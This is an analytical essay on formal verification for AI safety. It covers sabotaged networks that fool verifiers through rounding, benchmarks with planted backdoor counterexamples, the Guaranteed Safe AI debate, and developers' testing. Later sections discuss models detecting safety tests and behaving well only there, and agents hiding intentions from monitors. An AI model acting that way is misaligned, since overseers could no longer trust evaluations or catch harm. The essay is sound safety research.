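Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations on four kinds of hidden behaviour, and every configuration missed at least two. The verifiers may have been right about the network in exact real-number arithmetic, but the network that runs rounds its calculations. Because these networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result matters most to someone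 who receives a policy from a supplier they don't trust.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network can amplify them by any factor. Restricting the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers is sounder because it eliminates rounding errors. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation also works if the deployed computation always runs in the same order and the verifier copies its order, precision and rounding. The proof then applies only to that setup, so moving the policy to a different chip may require a new proof.

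### Checking the verifiers

Rounding also makes disagreements between verifiers harder to settle. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input region, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against the other tools. These rules make the decisions reproducible, but they can't settle every borderline case because the reference run itself uses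 rounded numbers.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's claim later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*).

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark makes such errors easier to detect by using properties that are false for a known reason. They train each network to misclassify secretly chosen inputs and to resist the usual attacks everywhere else. They then discard every case in which a stronger attack finds a counterexample. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples and exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

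The original benchmark also includes ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. But in the 2025 competition version, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every property is false. A tool could avoid penalties on that version by never reporting a proof, so avoiding them is weak evidence that the tool is sound elsewhere.

Passing SoundnessBench shows only that a verifier avoids the errors that the benchmark's networks can trigger. Some verifiers also produce a proof that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the search that found it. Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is tied to one verifier and can't test most others. The checked proof also has to account for rounding on the machine that runs the policy, or it may not apply there.

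## What a proof about a general-purpose AI system would need

Most of the policies discussed so far steer vehicles, balance poles or manage stocks, and their designers can list what the policy observes and what it can do. A language-model agent contains a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an e-mail or running a command, and adds the results to the network's next input. The agent still maps observations to actions in a closed loop, but each observation is a whole transcript. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 1,000 tokens.

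*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, argues that the most capable systems need something close to a proof. Its proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The result can be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

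### Why tests might not be enough

The argument starts from the limits of testing, which can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

Tests that find no failures support a numerical bound if the test inputs resemble those in use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this condition to fail for advanced AI, because powerful systems create new situations and because a system might detect a test and behave well only there. A proof over all inputs doesn't have this weakness, since it holds even if the system can distinguish tests from real use. This seems to be the best argument for proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them.

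The paper also appeals to the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a detailed criticism of the proposal, argues that structural engineers use models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and that nobody treats the estimates as guarantees. The history of bridges seems to be better evidence for good models and generous safety margins than for proofs.

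### The world model

The world model has to predict what would happen after any output the agent might produce, in enough detail to tell whether the specification holds. Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still.

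Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Removing the software risk would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

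Biology is harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data on the system's starting conditions. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

The position paper gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, that is 37%. An agent that takes one step per second would need an ε of about one in 8.6 million to keep the guarantee at 99% for a day. It is hard to see how anyone could establish an error rate that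 low for a model that includes people.

Another reply is that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. But a verifier has to predict the consequences of everything the agent might do, not just of the one working plan an attacker needs. The accurate predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

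They add, correctly, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But some assumptions are much easier to examine than others. For example, it is simpler to investigate whether a system can do much damage yet than whether a model of the economy is accurate.

The paper suggests modelling people nondeterministically. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. This extends the interval models of earlier sections and has the same drawback. If the set contains everything a person could do, it includes responding to any e-mail with violence, so only an agent that never sends e-mail would pass.

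In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, answers that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter replies that a physicist who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure, because scientists use observations to find the right approximations at each level. This dispute probably matters little for an e-mail agent, because nobody will model the recipient of a message from elementary particles, and nobody has agreed on a list of higher-level variables either. The state would have to include the contents of other people's computers, who reads each message, and what those readers already believe.

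### The specification

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after public deliberation. They acknowledge that this is hard for a general-purpose system. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a capable system optimises against it.

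Dickson uses misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, and a chatbot's designers can't know whether a reply will end up in a private message or a political speech.

Harm to other systems is hard to define even when only software is involved. One commenter under the essay imagines a program that, through a series of apparently innocent interactions, triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as intended, but to prove that it endangers nothing else, they would have to describe every way the rest of the internet can break. An agent with a command line and a web browser could cause this kind of accident during ordinary work.

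Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, not just practical ones, partly because even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness by itself is a weak objection, since many NP-complete problems have easy cases. But defining "harm" would still be difficult even with unlimited computation.

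Defenders reply that useful specifications can be much narrower. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take years of simulated human biology, and *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the task as needing a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But a commenter points out that the position paper's example is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can check an order against a list without simulating human biology. The proof then doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, which is a serious gap if the worry is that AI will help people design new ones.

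The same approach works for the e-mail agent. Suppose a small program sits between the network and the mail server and blocks every message to an address outside the company. A proof about that program holds whatever the network writes, so nobody has to analyse the network. However, the agent could still mislead a colleague into causing harm.

Omohundro proposes a more general version in which an untrusted AI has to supply a proof along with each design, program or action, and a trusted checker rejects anything without a valid proof. This suits tasks whose consequences are formal. In one of the position paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the proof has to show that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model for this task consists only of a list of permitted inputs and a description of what attackers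 can do. No comparable theorem is available for a task such as writing an e-mail to a customer, whose consequences are not formal.

Dickson also asks how a user would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A physical device may contain a faulty part or a hidden backdoor, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which network is producing the replies. The position paper proposes hardware with its own proofs, along with protocols that reveal tampering. That could help in a data centre that agrees to inspections, but a user at home would still have to trust the inspectors.

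### What researchers have proved about language models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Existing proofs cover far smaller systems or far simpler environments. Model checking has given exact results for language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, but only in small environments with known rules. Of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare, none that handles whole runs covers transformers, the type of network that language models use.

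A language model normally gives every token a positive probability. If the surrounding software samples from these probabilities without cutting off improbable tokens, the model can write any sentence that fits within the length limit, so no proof can show that it never writes a particular one. A proof can instead bound the probability of that sentence or establish a property of a filter on the output.

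Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, is one way to shorten proofs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to report the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 already require 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network, for example that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then bounds how much anything the explanation leaves out could shift the output, and counts as correct only the lists for which that shift is too small to change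 the answer.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and tested whether the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models was noise in the weights that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to allow for the worst-case error from each piece of noise, and these errors add up across the network.

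These bounds also concern average accuracy on a task with a known right answer. It is impossible to test every possible transcript of 1,000 tokens, so a proof about an agent would depend entirely on a good explanation and a specification to check it against.

A related approach extracts a program from the network, proves the program correct and runs it in the network's place. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an automated tool that analyzes a network trained to add numbers and generates a Python program that does the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the algorithm adds numbers of any size correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example but concludes that the approach is "not impossible", and proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Extending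 the approach from addition to the tasks people give language models would be a large step, because many of those tasks have no known algorithm that a person could write down.

### What AI-written proofs change

Much of the early scepticism about formal verification concerned the labour, because proving even simple properties of ordinary software used to take specialists a long time. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI systems to do this work and using a formal checker to confirm each result. A proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code, so people would have to trust only the checker, not the AI or its proof.

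This part of the plan now looks realistic. AI systems can train on the large mathematical library of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro wrote that these systems were improving rapidly and cited experts who expected them to prove theorems at the level of people with PhDs by 2026. Because a computer does the checking, a proof about a neural network could be far longer than anyone could read.

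Mathematicians can usually agree on what a conjecture means before anyone proves it. Agreeing on a theorem about an AI agent would be harder, because the theorem would have to include billions of weights, a model of the environment and a definition of acceptable behaviour. Lean can check that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem expresses what people meant. If the environment model omits a company's customers, for example, even a correct proof won't cover them.

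Better provers also can't prove false statements, and some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety. Developers would have to design systems that are easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with theorem proving but expected little help with models and specifications before superhuman AI arrives, by which time it would be too late. He argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, so more workers at expert level may not be enough. Progress in mathematics is a reason to be less confident about such forecasts. But modeling a human body, unlike proving a theorem, requires many measurements, and faster reasoning alone doesn't produce them.

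The position paper also suggests asking AI for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. That would expose many mistakes before deployment, although somebody would still have to decide which specification is right in each case.

### What developers rely on instead

In practice, developers base their safety arguments on tests, monitoring and judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed examples. Its section on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered the relevant threats. The overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

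The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the section in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the low rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication.

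An argument from limited capability has an advantage over a proof because it needs no definition of harm and no model of other people. If a system can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its intentions matter much less. But the argument has to be made again for every new model, and it requires an upper limit on what the model can do. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish such a limit from the tasks alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, the length of the tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

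Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could verify or falsify. The guaranteed-safe proposal is useful here even if nobody completes a proof, because an explicit specification and world model would give reviewers something definite to dispute.

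### When a model suspects a test

Most of the evidence for developers' claims comes from watching models in tests. In 96% of cases in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI also says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

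If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, this would normally give an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. But suppose the model classifies 96% of these runs as likely tests, always behaves well when it does, and never classifies real use this way. Then only the other 120 runs are evidence about real use, and they give a bound of about 2.5%. Getting back to 0.1% would take about 75,000 tests without a failure. Even that assumes the runs not classified as likely tests are typical of real use, but they may be easier. If the model classifies every run as a likely test, no number of passed tests gives a bound on its failure rate in real use.

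The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion, and considering a possibility is not the same as believing it. If the model were just as suspicious in ordinary work, and suspicion affected it in the same way there, tests could still be representative. Evaluators need to know how its behaviour differs between tests and real use, which they can't learn from the tests alone. More realistic tests would help, as would checks on behaviour in deployment.

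Developers therefore also use monitors, often other language models, that read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. If the agent attempts something harmful in one run in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses one attempt in 1,000, harm occurs in one run in a million. This kind of calculation, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe, is standard in safety engineering, but it depends on independence. If the attempts that occur are exactly the ones the monitor misses, harm still occurs in one run in 1,000. The monitor's miss rate usually also comes from tests, and an agent that hides its intentions may be much harder to catch than the examples in those tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than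 the institute had expected.
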